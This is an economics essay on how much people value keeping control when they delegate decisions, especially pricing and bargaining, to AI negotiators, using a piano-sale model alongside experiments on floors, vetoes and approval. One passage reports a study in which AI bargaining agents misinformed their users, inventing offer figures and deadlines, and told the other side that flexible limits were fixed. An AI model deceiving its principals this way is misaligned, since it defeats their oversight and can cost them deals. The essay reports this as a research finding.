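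In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf vary what participants earn if they cede control to an algorithm, which reveals how much extra each person needs to do so. For example, a participant who hands over a forecast for a bonus of £2, but not for £1, needs somewhere between the two. Telling participants how accurate the algorithm was made them more willing to rely on it under some of the terms offered, so part of the reluctance came from not knowing how good it was. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf describe the method as a measure of algorithm aversion, but without a human agent for comparison, the amount would include a preference for making one's own decisions as well as a dislike of algorithms.

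Studies of robo-advisers, programs that manage people's investments, have the same problem. In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2022), participants could spread investments themselves or leave the job to a program that always chose what would earn them most on average. Those who turned the program down gave up expected earnings, but they might also have turned down an equally good human adviser.

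People don't always hold on to decisions. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises experiments in which participants chose between lotteries. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings. Noticeably fewer would delegate to one that used their previous choices to try to choose as they would, while avoiding obviously poor options.

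A simple desire for control doesn't predict this, because both algorithms take over the whole decision. Perhaps participants were glad to be spared the arithmetic but didn't want a machine to work out their tastes. They may also have doubted that it could. The researchers rule out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as the main reason.

The piano's owner may be willing to let a program estimate what a buyer will pay, which she can't easily calculate herself. She may not be willing to let it decide how long she would wait for a better offer, even if it would do both tasks well, because that decision is a judgment about what she wants.

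### How other people respond to the machine

A principal may also choose not to delegate a decision to a program because of how other people will react. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment based on the trust game, in which a lender can lend money to a borrower who may choose not to repay it. Lenders could make the decision themselves or delegate it.

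Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated, and the drop was larger when an algorithm had made the decision than when a person had, even though borrowers had the same financial incentives and could observe the same things in both cases. Borrowers explained that the lender had shown little effort or involvement. Principals in Argenton and colleagues' experiment also lost credit for fair decisions that they had delegated. Lenders seem to lose credit even when they delegate to an algorithm, which can't be given the credit instead.

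Lenders were still more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person. Some may not have foreseen how borrowers would react. A lender who did foresee it could have protected her money by refusing to use the algorithm, and an observer who ignored repayment would then overstate how much she valued control.

People also sometimes avoid negotiating with machines. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 480 participants who played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Responders could choose to bargain with a human, a human with an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI system. People acted against their own financial interest to avoid bargaining with AI.

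The responders in this experiment faced an AI opponent and never had to decide whether to let an AI act for them, so Erlei and colleagues did not measure reluctance to delegate. Someone might hate haggling with a program but gladly use one to haggle for her. But if buyers would rather lose money than deal with an owner's program, the owner has a reason to negotiate in person, whether or not she enjoys it.

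### Who controls the air conditioning?

Some electricity companies pay households for the right to switch off their appliances remotely when supply is short. Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, investigated whether people ask for more money to join such programmes because they value control. In her example, a household would pay up to $3 for an hour of air conditioning on a hot afternoon. It normally pays $0.75, but on one day in ten the wind drops and electricity runs short.

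Under one contract, the company then turns the air conditioner off. Under the other, it raises the price to $3.35 an hour, which is more than the cooling is worth to the household, so the household turns it off. Under both contracts, the air conditioner is off on the same days and the household pays the same bill. If the household cares only about outcomes, it should value the contracts equally. If it prefers the second, it is willing to pay to turn the air conditioner off itself.

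Korting studied the idea in a laboratory task with 180 Cornell students. They earned $1 for each word they found in a grid of letters. They had 30 seconds, but could pay for another 30. She then offered them a gamble with an 80 per cent chance that they could buy the extra time for $1.25 and a 20 per cent chance that they couldn't buy it at any price. Each student named the highest fixed price for the extra time that they would prefer to this gamble.

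Suppose the extra time is worth $3 to a student. If she can buy it, it costs her $1.25. If she can't, she misses something worth $3, which is as bad for her as having to pay $3 for it. A student who didn't care about control or risk should therefore accept a fixed price of up to

0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $3 = $1.60.

If she would accept $1.90, her control premium is 30 cents, or about 19 per cent of the predicted price. That is large compared with her average loss of 35 cents from missing the chance to buy, which costs her $1.75 and happens one time in five.

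Korting found an average premium of between 9 and 32 per cent, and 76 per cent of the students had a positive one. The premium measured in money rose almost in proportion to the stakes and to the chance of losing control. Bartling and colleagues also found that it rose with the stakes. This pattern suggests that an electricity company couldn't overcome the reluctance with a small flat payment for joining, since households with more to lose would want more.

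The students in this experiment lost the option by a random draw, not to a machine or another person. This makes the study less direct evidence about automated programs than its subject suggests, but it helps separate the motives. Neither a wish for power nor resentment of someone else's interference can explain the premium, which leaves motives that a program would also trigger.

The students may have overestimated what the option to buy was worth. Korting reports that their stated reasons were consistent with this, and that a tendency to exaggerate small probabilities couldn't explain it. If they did overestimate the option, some of the premium reflects a mistake about instrumental value rather than a taste for control. Korting also excluded 137 people under preregistered rules, for reasons such as failing attention checks or giving inconsistent answers. This made the measurements cleaner,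 but the result describes people who coped well with a demanding task.

Actual programmes have trouble attracting households. Korting cites a 2016 industry report on 32 of them, in which participation ranged from 0.3 to 30.4 per cent and averaged 9.4 per cent. In surveys and focus groups, people often say they dislike being controlled and don't trust energy companies. A household that expects the company to switch off its cooling more often than promised has a practical reason to refuse, so low participation is weak evidence of how much people value control for its own sake.

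### Doing the work and having the final say

Software can also do most of a task and leave the last step to a person. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 everyday tasks in nine areas of life, from finding recipes to interpreting symptoms. Each person said how much of one task from each area an AI should do, from none to all, assuming it could do the whole task.

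People wanted more automation in communication and travel, and less in mental health, physical health and professional work. They also wanted more when they trusted the AI, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less when they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. That worry is close to authorship, since it concerns what a person loses by not doing something herself, even if it is done well. Worries about privacy made no difference once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for the other factors.

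Respondents who wanted any automation then described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the AI carries out much of the work while a person stays involved, oversees it or has the final say. They sorted the answers by what each one asked for, and an answer could fall into several groups:

| What the answer asked for | Share of answers |
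|---|---|
| Help, guidance or working together | 66.2% |
| The AI to carry out the task or take action itself | 48.0% |
| Explicit review, approval, choice or final authority for the person | 8.8% |

There is much stronger evidence that people want to stay involved than that they want the final say. Fewer than one in eleven answers explicitly kept a right to review or decide. That probably understates how many people want this right, because the question was about how the AI should do the task. Someone who writes "book me the cheapest flight" may assume she will see the flight before paying, or she may be content never to see it.

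How much of a task an AI should do is also a separate question from who should decide. The piano's owner could automate nearly all of the work by letting a program photograph the piano, write the advertisement and answer every buyer, and still keep the decision right by setting the price herself. Another owner might do all of that work herself and let the program set the price.

Wheeler and colleagues cite a larger survey of occupations by Shao and colleagues, covering 844 work tasks, in which workers also wanted to stay involved. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

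Respondents in these surveys didn't have to accept a worse flight or a lower salary to keep the right of approval, so nobody can calculate a control premium from their answers. If people value even a small part in the result, as the work on adjustable forecasts suggests, a right of approval might satisfy them without making results much worse. Results would suffer more if people rejected good decisions, or if the agent had to act before they could reply.

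## How much discretion would a control premium lead people to grant an AI negotiator?

The piano's owner can keep some control without approving every price by setting a minimum and letting the program negotiate freely above it. If she values control, she may set the minimum higher than is good for her earnings, or refuse to use the program at all. Nobody appears to have measured how a taste for control affects the limits people set for an AI negotiator. The calculations below use invented premiums, and only illustrate what such a taste would imply in the piano example.

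### Setting a floor

Call the minimum f, on the same scale from 0 (£1,000) to 1 (£2,000). The program knows the right price θ and aims for θ − b. If that is below the floor, it charges f instead. The owner's loss therefore depends on the buyer:

- If the right price is above f + b, the program charges what it aimed for and she loses b². The chance of this is 1 − f − b.
- If the right price is lower, the program charges f and she loses (f − θ)². Adding up these losses for every θ from 0 to f + b gives (f³ + b³)/3.

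Her expected loss is

b²(1 − f − b) + (f³ + b³)/3.

Raising the floor slightly moves the price further from the right one for buyers whose right price is below the floor, and this increases her loss at a rate of f². It also corrects some of the program's underpricing for buyers whose right price is just above the floor, and this reduces her loss at a rate of b². The two effects balance at f = b, so the best floor for a program that underprices by £200 is £1,200. Her average loss is then 0.0293, or £29.33, compared with £40 if she sets no floor.

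Now suppose she also feels a cost k for each unit of discretion, where one unit is the whole £1,000 range. A floor of f leaves the program 1 − f units, so raising it has an extra benefit of k. The effects balance when f² = b² + k, which gives

f = √(b² + k).

If k is 0.05, she feels a cost of £5 for every £100 of discretion she grants. Her floor rises from 0.2 to 0.3, or from £1,200 to £1,300. Her expected loss rises from 0.0293 to 0.0317, so she gives up an average of £2.33 a sale to avoid £5 of discomfort. This control premium is small because setting the floor slightly above the best one adds little to her expected loss.

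The same owner would look much more attached to control if she had to choose between a free hand and no delegation. With a free hand, she would lose £40 to bad pricing and feel discomfort worth £50 to her to avoid. Together these exceed the £83 she loses by deciding alone, so she would refuse to delegate and give up £43 in expected money. Most of the experiments with human agents offered only this all-or-nothing choice. People who showed a large premium in them might therefore tighten an agent's limits only modestly when they can set those limits themselves.

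### Minding delegation itself

Another owner might dislike handing over the pricing decision, however narrow the limits. Suppose this costs her a fixed £30, or 0.03. She will give the program a free hand only if b² + 0.03 is less than 1/12, so the largest bias she will accept is about 0.231 instead of 0.289. She turns down a program that underprices by £250, because the £21 a sale it would save her is less than £30.

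If she delegates, she pays the £30 premium whatever floor she sets, so the best floor is still b. The premium leads her to refuse some useful programs, but it doesn't make her set tighter limits on the ones she accepts. Being able to set a floor can still persuade her to delegate to a program she would otherwise refuse. With a £1,250 floor, the program that underprices by £250 saves her £42, which is more than the £30 premium.

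| | No premium | £50 for the full range of discretion | £30 for delegating at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor she sets if the program underprices by £200 | £1,200 | £1,300 | £1,200 |
| Underpricing at which she refuses a free hand | £289 | £183 | £231 |
| Underpricing at which she refuses even with a floor | £500 | £281 | £297 |

As the bottom row shows, a cost per unit of discretion also ends in refusal if the program is biased enough.

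There is only indirect evidence on whether people's reluctance to give up control grows with the amount they give up or is fixed. In Korting's word game, the premium rose almost in proportion to the chance of losing control, which resembles the first pattern. In the work on adjustable forecasts, how much people were allowed to change the forecast mattered little, which points instead to a fixed reluctance that goes away once they have any part in the result.

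In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, answers about personal finance fall between the two. People wanted AI to do none of the task in 18.7 per cent of answers and all of it in 17.0 per cent. A fixed cost alone would push people towards these extremes, but nearly two thirds of the answers were in between. However, these answers concern how much of the work AI should do, not who should decide.

### What the human experiments predict

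A researcher who knows the program's bias, b, can calculate k from the floor, f, that an owner sets, because k = f² − b². The researcher can then test whether the findings with human agents also hold for AI negotiators.

When Bartling and colleagues doubled the stakes, the value of control roughly doubled too. If the same is true of discretion, the owner of a piano worth between £10,000 and £20,000 should set a floor of £13,000, which is as far up the range, proportionally, as before. If she still put the cost of granting discretion over the whole range at only £50, she would set the floor at about £12,120, close to the £12,000 that maximises her earnings.

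The other main finding from the delegation game was that people valued control for itself less when the conflict of interest was high. A smaller gap between the owner's floor and the best one would not by itself show this, because the gap narrows as the bias grows even if k stays the same. With k at 0.05, she sets her floor £145 too high when the program underprices by £100, but only £85 too high when it underprices by £250. Her taste for control has weakened only if the k calculated from her floors also falls.

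The cleanest test would use an unbiased program. An owner who cared only about earnings would set no floor for it, while an owner with a k of 0.05 would set a floor of about £1,224 and lose £3.73 a sale. Owners would have to believe that the program was unbiased, because anyone who suspected it of underpricing would have a financial reason to set a floor.

People may also prefer arrangements that leave them the final decision. One of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". If an owner feels no loss of control when she approves each price, she should prefer doing that to giving the AI a minimum price that earns her the same, even if approval causes some delay.

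### Four ways to keep some control

An owner who wants to limit an AI negotiator can set a minimum price, approve each price, reserve time to object, or take the AI's advice and set the price herself.

A floor adds no delay, but it uses only what she knew when she set it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. In this experiment, 69 of the company's employees told its AI model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, in interviews of less than ten minutes. Their agents then made 186 deals without consulting them. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. No price limit would have prevented that, but he could have caught it if the agent had asked him first. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

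Park argues from the theory of incomplete contracts that nobody can list every contingency in advance, so much depends on who has the right to decide when something unexpected happens.

Approval gives the owner that right, but its value depends on what happens if she refuses. In *Veto-Based Delegation*, Mylovanov (2005) proved that, under fairly general conditions, a principal with a veto can get any result she could get by setting limits, provided she chooses the right fallback. In the piano example, a fallback of £1,200 gives the same results as a £1,200 floor. If the program proposes £1,100, she refuses and the price becomes £1,200. If it proposes £1,400, she can infer that the right price is £1,600, and she agrees because refusing would lower the price to £1,200.

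If she can refuse and then name any price, the program has a reason to slant its proposals, as the dealer did when she asked his advice. Mylovanov shows that both sides do worse if a principal keeps too much freedom to overrule. He also uses the choice of fallback to explain why economists disagree about vetoes. Dessein found that letting the agent decide freely is usually better than keeping a veto, while Marino found in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* that a veto is better if it stops the agent from proposing bad projects and such projects are common enough.

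With a veto window, a proposal takes effect unless the owner rejects it in time, whereas an approval rule requires her to accept it first. Mylovanov gives the example of the British parliament, which must explicitly approve some delegated legislation, while other measures become law unless it rejects them within 40 days. A veto window saves the owner from having to answer every message, but if she stops reading them, everything the program proposes will take effect.

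The table compares the four arrangements for a program that underprices by £200. The last column adds the owner's discomfort, set at £5 for each £100 of discretion.

| Arrangement | Information that affects the price | Delay | Average loss | Loss plus discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of £1,300 | The program's, and what the owner knew at the start | None | £32 | £67 |
| Approval, with a £1,200 fallback | The program's, and anything the owner has learnt since | Until she answers | £29 | £29 |
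| Veto window, with the same fallback | The same if she checks; otherwise only the program's | Up to the length of the window | £29 if she always checks, £40 if she never does | £29 to £90 |
| Advice only | A vague version of the program's, and the owner's | Until she sets a price | £61 | £61 |

The losses leave out the cost of delay and the benefit of anything she learns. Without a premium, she would choose a £1,200 floor over advice, because it loses her £29 instead of £61. With the premium, she would prefer advice, and would accept delays costing up to £37 a sale to have approval instead of a floor. So the £1,300 floor is a good prediction only if she can't get approval or advice. Otherwise, wanting the final say could cost her far more than the £2.33 she loses by setting her floor too high.

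### Whether approval works with AI negotiators

These figures assume that the owner understands what she is approving. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested eight AI models in seven bargaining games. In some runs, an agent had only written information about its user's preferences. In others, it could consult a user, who had to approve the final deal but couldn't see the messages between the two agents. A language model simulated the users.

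On average, agents with a user earned 13.7 per cent more than agents without one and made 5.0 offers per game instead of 2.9. The gain doesn't seem to have come from the right to refuse a deal, because it disappeared when the user gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". About half of it remained when the user spoke freely at the start and gave stock replies afterwards, which suggests that a good briefing can provide much of the benefit of staying involved.

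Agents also misinformed their users about the negotiation in about 13 per cent of games. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. An owner who approves prices based on such reports has less control than she thinks. Pan and colleagues counted several kinds of misconduct towards users, and the overall rate ranged from 1.6 per cent of games for one model to 50 per cent for another.

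This behaviour doesn't look like the strategic shading in the theory of advice, since it had almost no relation to what the agents earned. If a program always reported honestly, advice would be the best of the four arrangements apart from the delay, because the owner could ask it for the right price, charge exactly that and lose nothing.

An agent can also misstate its user's limits to the other party. Pan and colleagues found that agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35 per cent of games with a user, compared with 2.92 per cent without a user. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent then told the other side that it was non-negotiable. An owner who hopes for £1,300 but would take £1,200 could lose a sale this way.

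Developers can write a strict limit into a program's instructions. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI bargaining, forbids a program acting for a buyer from accepting a price above the most the buyer would pay, or revealing that figure to the seller. Above that price, the buyer is better off with no deal. The £1,200 floor is meant instead to correct the program's bias, but it also needs to be kept secret, because a buyer who knew the floor could hold out for that price.

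### What the prediction depends on

The rule f = b assumes that every right price in the range is equally likely. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example in which a single limit is not the best rule. In a version adapted to a seller, the program underprices by £100, and the right price is either £1,100 or £1,600, with equal chances. If the owner allows only those two prices, the program picks the right one each time. With the best floor, £1,100, it charges £1,500 when the right price is £1,600, and the owner loses £5 on average. An owner who insists on a short price list may therefore have good reason to, given what she knows about her buyers. Jia also shows that a principal who knows only the average of the possible values can protect herself better against the worst case by choosing the limit at random than by fixing it.

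The rule also assumes that the price the program aims for rises with the right price. A program designed only to close a deal would always charge the floor, the lowest price allowed. The owner's best choice would then be to set the floor at £1,500 and lose £83, the same as if she had no program. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) analyses agents of this kind, whose preferences don't depend on what they know, and makes a case for giving the principal a veto.

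The form of the cost k is a guess too. If every pound of discretion bothered the owner equally, she would also forbid the program to charge more than £1,700, which few sellers are likely to do. If only the possibility of low prices bothers her, she would still set a floor of £1,300, but k would then measure her worry about selling too cheaply as well as her taste for control.

We also can't tell from the experiments how large the control premium should be. Freundt and colleagues' participants would pay about 5 per cent of a gamble's value to choose for themselves. If the owner applies that percentage to a £1,500 sale, her premium is £75, and she will give full discretion only to a program that underprices by less than about £91. If she applies it to the £83 she stands to lose by deciding alone, her premium is £4, and she will accept a program that underprices by up to £281.

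The least supported assumption is that k is the same for a machine as for a person. If the owner minds a program deciding for her only as much as people in Freundt and colleagues' experiment minded a coin deciding for them, k falls to about a half or a fifth of its value, and her floor drops from £1,300 to about £1,255 or £1,224. But k could also be higher for a machine. An owner who likes to decide and has nothing against algorithms would set the same floor for a dealer and a program with the same bias. An owner who objects only to algorithms would set the best floor for the dealer and a higher one for the program, if she used it at all.

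## What do people do when an AI can bargain for them?

In most experiments with AI negotiators, people write instructions and an agent then bargains alone. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) instead gave 243 people an AI that could bargain for them and let them decide each turn whether to use it.

Participants played online in 81 groups of three. Each player began each game with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them, picked at random, made the trade. Each game ended after nine offers, three from each player.

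Suppose a red chip is worth 80 cents to one player and 20 cents to another, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player trades four green chips for four of the second player's red ones, each gains $1.20, for a joint gain of $2.40. If they trade seven chips each way, the joint gain is $4.20. Players who propose small, cautious trades therefore miss some of the possible gains.

Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each:

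- The adviser recommended a move and gave its reasons. The player could submit the recommendation, change it or ignore it.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but couldn't change or veto what it did.

All three ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had access to the player's own chip values. On every turn the player could use the AI or act alone, and the other players never learned which she chose. She could let the delegate make one offer and make the next herself, but she couldn't give it a limit, such as the worst swap it was allowed to accept. Participants earned $10 plus a bonus of about $4.50, equal to their average gain over the three games.

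### Preferences and actual use

Afterwards, Zhu and colleagues asked participants which kind of help they would prefer if they played again. The first row of the table gives their answers, and the other rows show how much they had used each kind.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would prefer it in another game | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Used it for at least one offer | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |
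| Share of offers made with it | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Share of replies made with it | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |

The remaining 21.4 per cent wanted no AI at all.

In the survey, more than twice as many people preferred the adviser as preferred the delegate, but they had used the two almost equally in the game. When they had a delegate, they let it make nearly half their offers, about six percentage points less than the share they made with the adviser. For replies, the difference was two points. Actual use is better evidence of how reluctant people were to delegate, because only moves in the game affected their pay. But nobody could choose between the adviser and the delegate in the same game, so the comparison isn't direct.

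Participants used the AI much more for making offers than for answering them. This difference is more likely to reflect how much help they needed than a wish for the final say, since people need less help to answer yes or no than to design a swap. Some of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents did express that wish, and it could explain the gap with the delegate, because players who answer offers themselves decide which trades they enter. But the gap was just as wide with the adviser, which left the final say to the player for both making and answering offers.

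Of the people who asked the adviser for an offer, 70.6 per cent submitted it unchanged. The others made the trade smaller about half the time and larger more than a third of the time, so their edits reduced the average trade by only 0.58 chips. People paid less attention to the coach. Only 30.5 per cent changed an offer after reading its comments, and people kept their first reply 96 per cent of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

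Some of these players may have been short of time. They had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than ten of those seconds to respond. The delegate then made the move itself, but a player with an adviser or a coach still had to read the response and decide what to do. The time limit therefore made advice look less useful than it might be in a slower negotiation. It can't explain why people preferred the adviser to the delegate, because it should have made them favor the delegate.

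### Whether the delegate earned more

A player who makes a decision herself instead of leaving it to the delegate gives up money only if the delegate would have bargained better. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's total gain as a share of the most it could have gained if everyone's chip values had been known. They compared the results with those of 72 groups that had bargained without AI in an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025).

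Groups without AI achieved 0.537 of the possible gain, compared with 0.543 for groups with the adviser, 0.563 for groups with the coach and 0.621 for groups with the delegate. Taken alone, the delegate's improvement of 0.084 is statistically significant (p = 0.033). But the researchers made three such comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.10, which is not significant by the usual standard. They still describe the gain as significant in their abstract.

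Another weakness is that the baseline comes from earlier groups. They played under the same rules and for the same pay, but at a different time, and they may have differed in other ways. In a supplementary model that compares the delegate directly with the adviser and adjusts for how often people used the AI, the difference isn't significant (p = 0.28).

The improvement also looks too large. Groups in the delegate games did better than the AI did when it played all three seats in a simulation (0.595), even though people made more than half the offers and nearly three quarters of the replies themselves. People and the AI may have complemented each other, but chance is a simpler explanation.

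Even if delegating did raise the group's gain, a player who refused to delegate would not necessarily have lost money. The simulation measures how much three copies of the AI can create together, so it doesn't show whether one copy earns more for its owner when it bargains with people. A player's own gain, again as a share of the most the group could have gained, averaged 0.179 without AI and 0.207 in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues divide this difference of 0.028 by the share of people who used the delegate for at least one offer, which gives a benefit of 0.043 per user. Neither the difference nor the benefit per user is statistically significant.

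Dividing this way assumes that only people who delegated benefited. But people who never let the delegate make an offer gained 0.218 on average, compared with 0.201 for those who did. The estimated effect of using the AI more often on earnings was slightly negative and not significant.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates acted as "market-makers", proposing better trades that could benefit everyone in the group. People who never delegated an offer gained 21.6 per cent more than people in the groups without AI, though this difference was not quite significant even before correction (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after it). The researchers accept that good bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves. The adviser games support this explanation, because they had almost as many accepted AI-assisted offers, yet people who made all their own offers in those games did slightly worse than people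 in the groups without AI. If good bargainers were the ones who chose not to delegate, many of them may have lost nothing by keeping their decisions.

### Bigger trades, but more refusals

Zhu and colleagues argue for the delegate mainly on the quality of its offers. They report that accepted trades created a larger joint gain when the proposer had used AI, although the difference was significant only in the adviser games. Whether the AI was a better bargainer also depends on how often its offers were accepted.

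| Game and type of offer | Share accepted | Joint gain per accepted offer | Joint gain per offer made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, AI-assisted | 40.3% | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Adviser, manual | 49.8% | $2.68 | $1.33 |
| Coach, AI-assisted | 52.8% | $2.90 | $1.53 |
| Coach, manual | 49.6% | $2.75 | $1.36 |
| Delegate, AI-assisted | 45.9% | $3.29 | $1.51 |
| Delegate, manual | 50.7% | $3.11 | $1.58 |

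The last column multiplies the two before it. The acceptance rates match the reported number of accepted offers divided by the number made. In the adviser games, for instance, 157 of 315 manual offers led to a trade, which is 49.8 per cent. Zhu and colleagues, however, describe the rates as how often AI users and other players accepted the offers they received.

AI-assisted offers involved about 12 or 13 chips, compared with about 10 for manual ones. With the adviser and the delegate, these bigger trades created more value when accepted, but other players refused them more often. When refusals are counted as zero, the AI's offers did no better than people's own. This method slightly understates the value of the AI's offers, because the chips in a refused trade can still be swapped later. Still, the result gives a player who made her own offers little reason to think that doing so lost her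 money.

The figures also complicate Zhu and colleagues' "human filter" explanation for the delegate's advantage, which is that people with an adviser or a coach water down or ignore good suggestions, whereas the delegate's offers reach the other players intact. AI-assisted offers in the adviser games, including those that people had edited, created almost as much value per trade as the delegate's. Most of the difference between the two sets of games comes from the manual offers, which were worth $3.11 in the delegate games and $2.68 in the adviser games. This could be because better bargainers kept their turns instead of delegating them.

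Other players might also have treated the AI's offers differently if they had known the offers came from an AI. Zhu and colleagues hid this so that players would judge each offer on its merits, and they warn that the benefits to the group could disappear if players were told. Erlei and colleagues found that people give up money to avoid bargaining with AI, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

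Staying involved may be worth more in other kinds of bargaining. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, a user who could steer the agent and had to approve the deal raised their side's earnings by 35.8 per cent in a game about the price of a single item. The user made no significant difference in two games where the parties divided several goods they valued differently. Selling a piano is more like the single-item game, and chip trading is closer to the other two. However, language models played the users, so the simulations didn't test how well a real owner would steer her agent, or whether she would want to.

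### Control, caution or distrust

Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for the adviser as a control premium, an interpretation they made after seeing the results. Nobody paid for the adviser, so their survey can't show how much money people would give up to have it.

A player who cared only about money could also have preferred the adviser. She can always submit its recommendation unchanged, making the same offer the delegate would have made, or change it if she spots a mistake. Using the adviser takes only some extra time and effort. The researchers deliberately didn't tell participants how well the AI played, so it was sensible to want a chance to check its work.

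Even if the delegate was better, few people had much to lose by ignoring it. At the experiment's rate of pay, a benefit of 0.043 is worth about a dollar in one game and about 34 cents in the final bonus, which averaged three games. Participants in Owens and colleagues' study also kept control mainly when doing so cost them little.

Zhu and colleagues call algorithm aversion the simplest explanation, citing an earlier finding that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. But that finding fits both of the piano owners who turned down the pricing program: Ann, who likes to decide for herself, and Beth, who objects only to algorithms. Both would prefer a program that only advises, Ann because she would still make the decision and Beth because she could correct the algorithm. The researchers would have needed to offer a human delegate as well to distinguish these two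 motives.

Participants' own explanations don't settle it. One who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Zhu and colleagues say in their discussion that people who preferred the adviser overwhelmingly gave this kind of reason. But in their own classification of the answers, the most common reason for choosing the adviser was that it helped people do well. The classification, made with another Gemini model, also puts a wish for control and a distrust of AI in the same category, so it can't separate people like Ann from people like Beth.

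The 52 people who wanted no AI mostly gave reasons in that category. One of them wrote, "I don't trust AI bots," and felt better able to decide alone, which is a belief about who would do better rather than a desire to make the decisions. Overconfidence doesn't seem to have been the cause, because this group was the least confident of doing well before playing (3.63 on a five-point scale, compared with at least 4.00 for the others). They also found the games less tiring, so they may have felt less need for help. Among all participants, those who trusted AI more at the start used it more, but the correlation was only about 0.25, so trust accounts for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in use.

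People who edited the AI's offers may also have wanted to treat the other players fairly. Players without AI tend to propose even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, and Zhu and colleagues argue that such offers signal fairness and build trust. A person who wants to be fair has a reason to keep the decision from an agent whose only instruction is to maximise her gain. Similarly, some principals in Hausfeld and colleagues' experiment kept the decision so that they could choose the fair split.

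The people who chose the delegate mostly wanted an easier game. One of them wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision." Freundt and colleagues found a similar minority who would pay to have someone else choose between two gambles.

Zhu and colleagues propose giving the delegate a veto window, but they didn't test whether this would make people more willing to use it.

### Writing the instructions

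In other experiments with AI negotiators, people exercise control by instructing the agent beforehand. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the results with those of people bargaining directly.

Imas and colleagues found that outcomes varied at least as much when AI agents bargained for people as when people bargained for themselves, even though the same software replaced many different bargainers. Who wrote an agent's instructions mattered as much as the information and code that the agents shared, and often more. The writers' gender and personality helped to predict how well their agents did, even though the agents had no information about these traits. Sometimes these traits predicted the opposite of what they predict when people bargain with each other.

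Imas and colleagues also found large differences in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue what its owner wants. These differences make a control premium harder to measure. Suppose agents earn £50 more than people on average, but one seller writes such poor instructions that her agent would earn £20 less than she would. She is right to bargain for herself, yet a researcher who judged her by the average agent would conclude that she gave up £50 to keep control. The researcher has to compare each person with the agent that person would have sent.

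The experiment compared bargaining through an agent with bargaining in person. It did not compare different degrees of discretion, and neither did a much larger competition that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Entrants wrote and refined prompts for agents that then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. A later paper, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), reports totals of 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants for the competition. Consistent with familiar principles of negotiation, warmth, dominance and planning all affected how well agents did.

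Entrants could presumably write limits into their prompts, but the competition provides little evidence about reluctance to delegate. Everyone who entered had agreed to let an agent negotiate for them, and people who hate the idea would have stayed away.

Participants in Project Deal, the marketplace for Anthropic's employees, could not choose how much discretion to give their agents either, since the agents closed every deal without consulting them. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

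These answers are only weak evidence that people will pay to give up control, the opposite of a control premium. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, each had $100 from the organisers to spend, and their answers committed them to nothing. They would also have been paying for more than delegation, because the agents found buyers for unused things from home, which is useful even to someone who would rather agree the price herself.

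Instructions about style made little difference in this market. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more for an item, but they had also asked for about $26 more. Once Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less. This suggests the numbers a seller gives her agent matter more than the tone she asks it to take, although people who ask for more may also have better things to sell.

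The choice of model mattered more. In two of four parallel versions of the market, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. When both models sold the same item, Opus got $3.64 more for it on average, in a market where the median price was $12. People didn't notice the difference, and they rated the two models' deals almost identically for fairness. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred what the weaker one had bought and sold for them.

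An owner who can't see how well her agent bargains will find it hard to decide how much discretion to give it. She may refuse a good agent because she can't tell that it is good. If so, a record of its results would do more to change her mind than the right to approve its deals.

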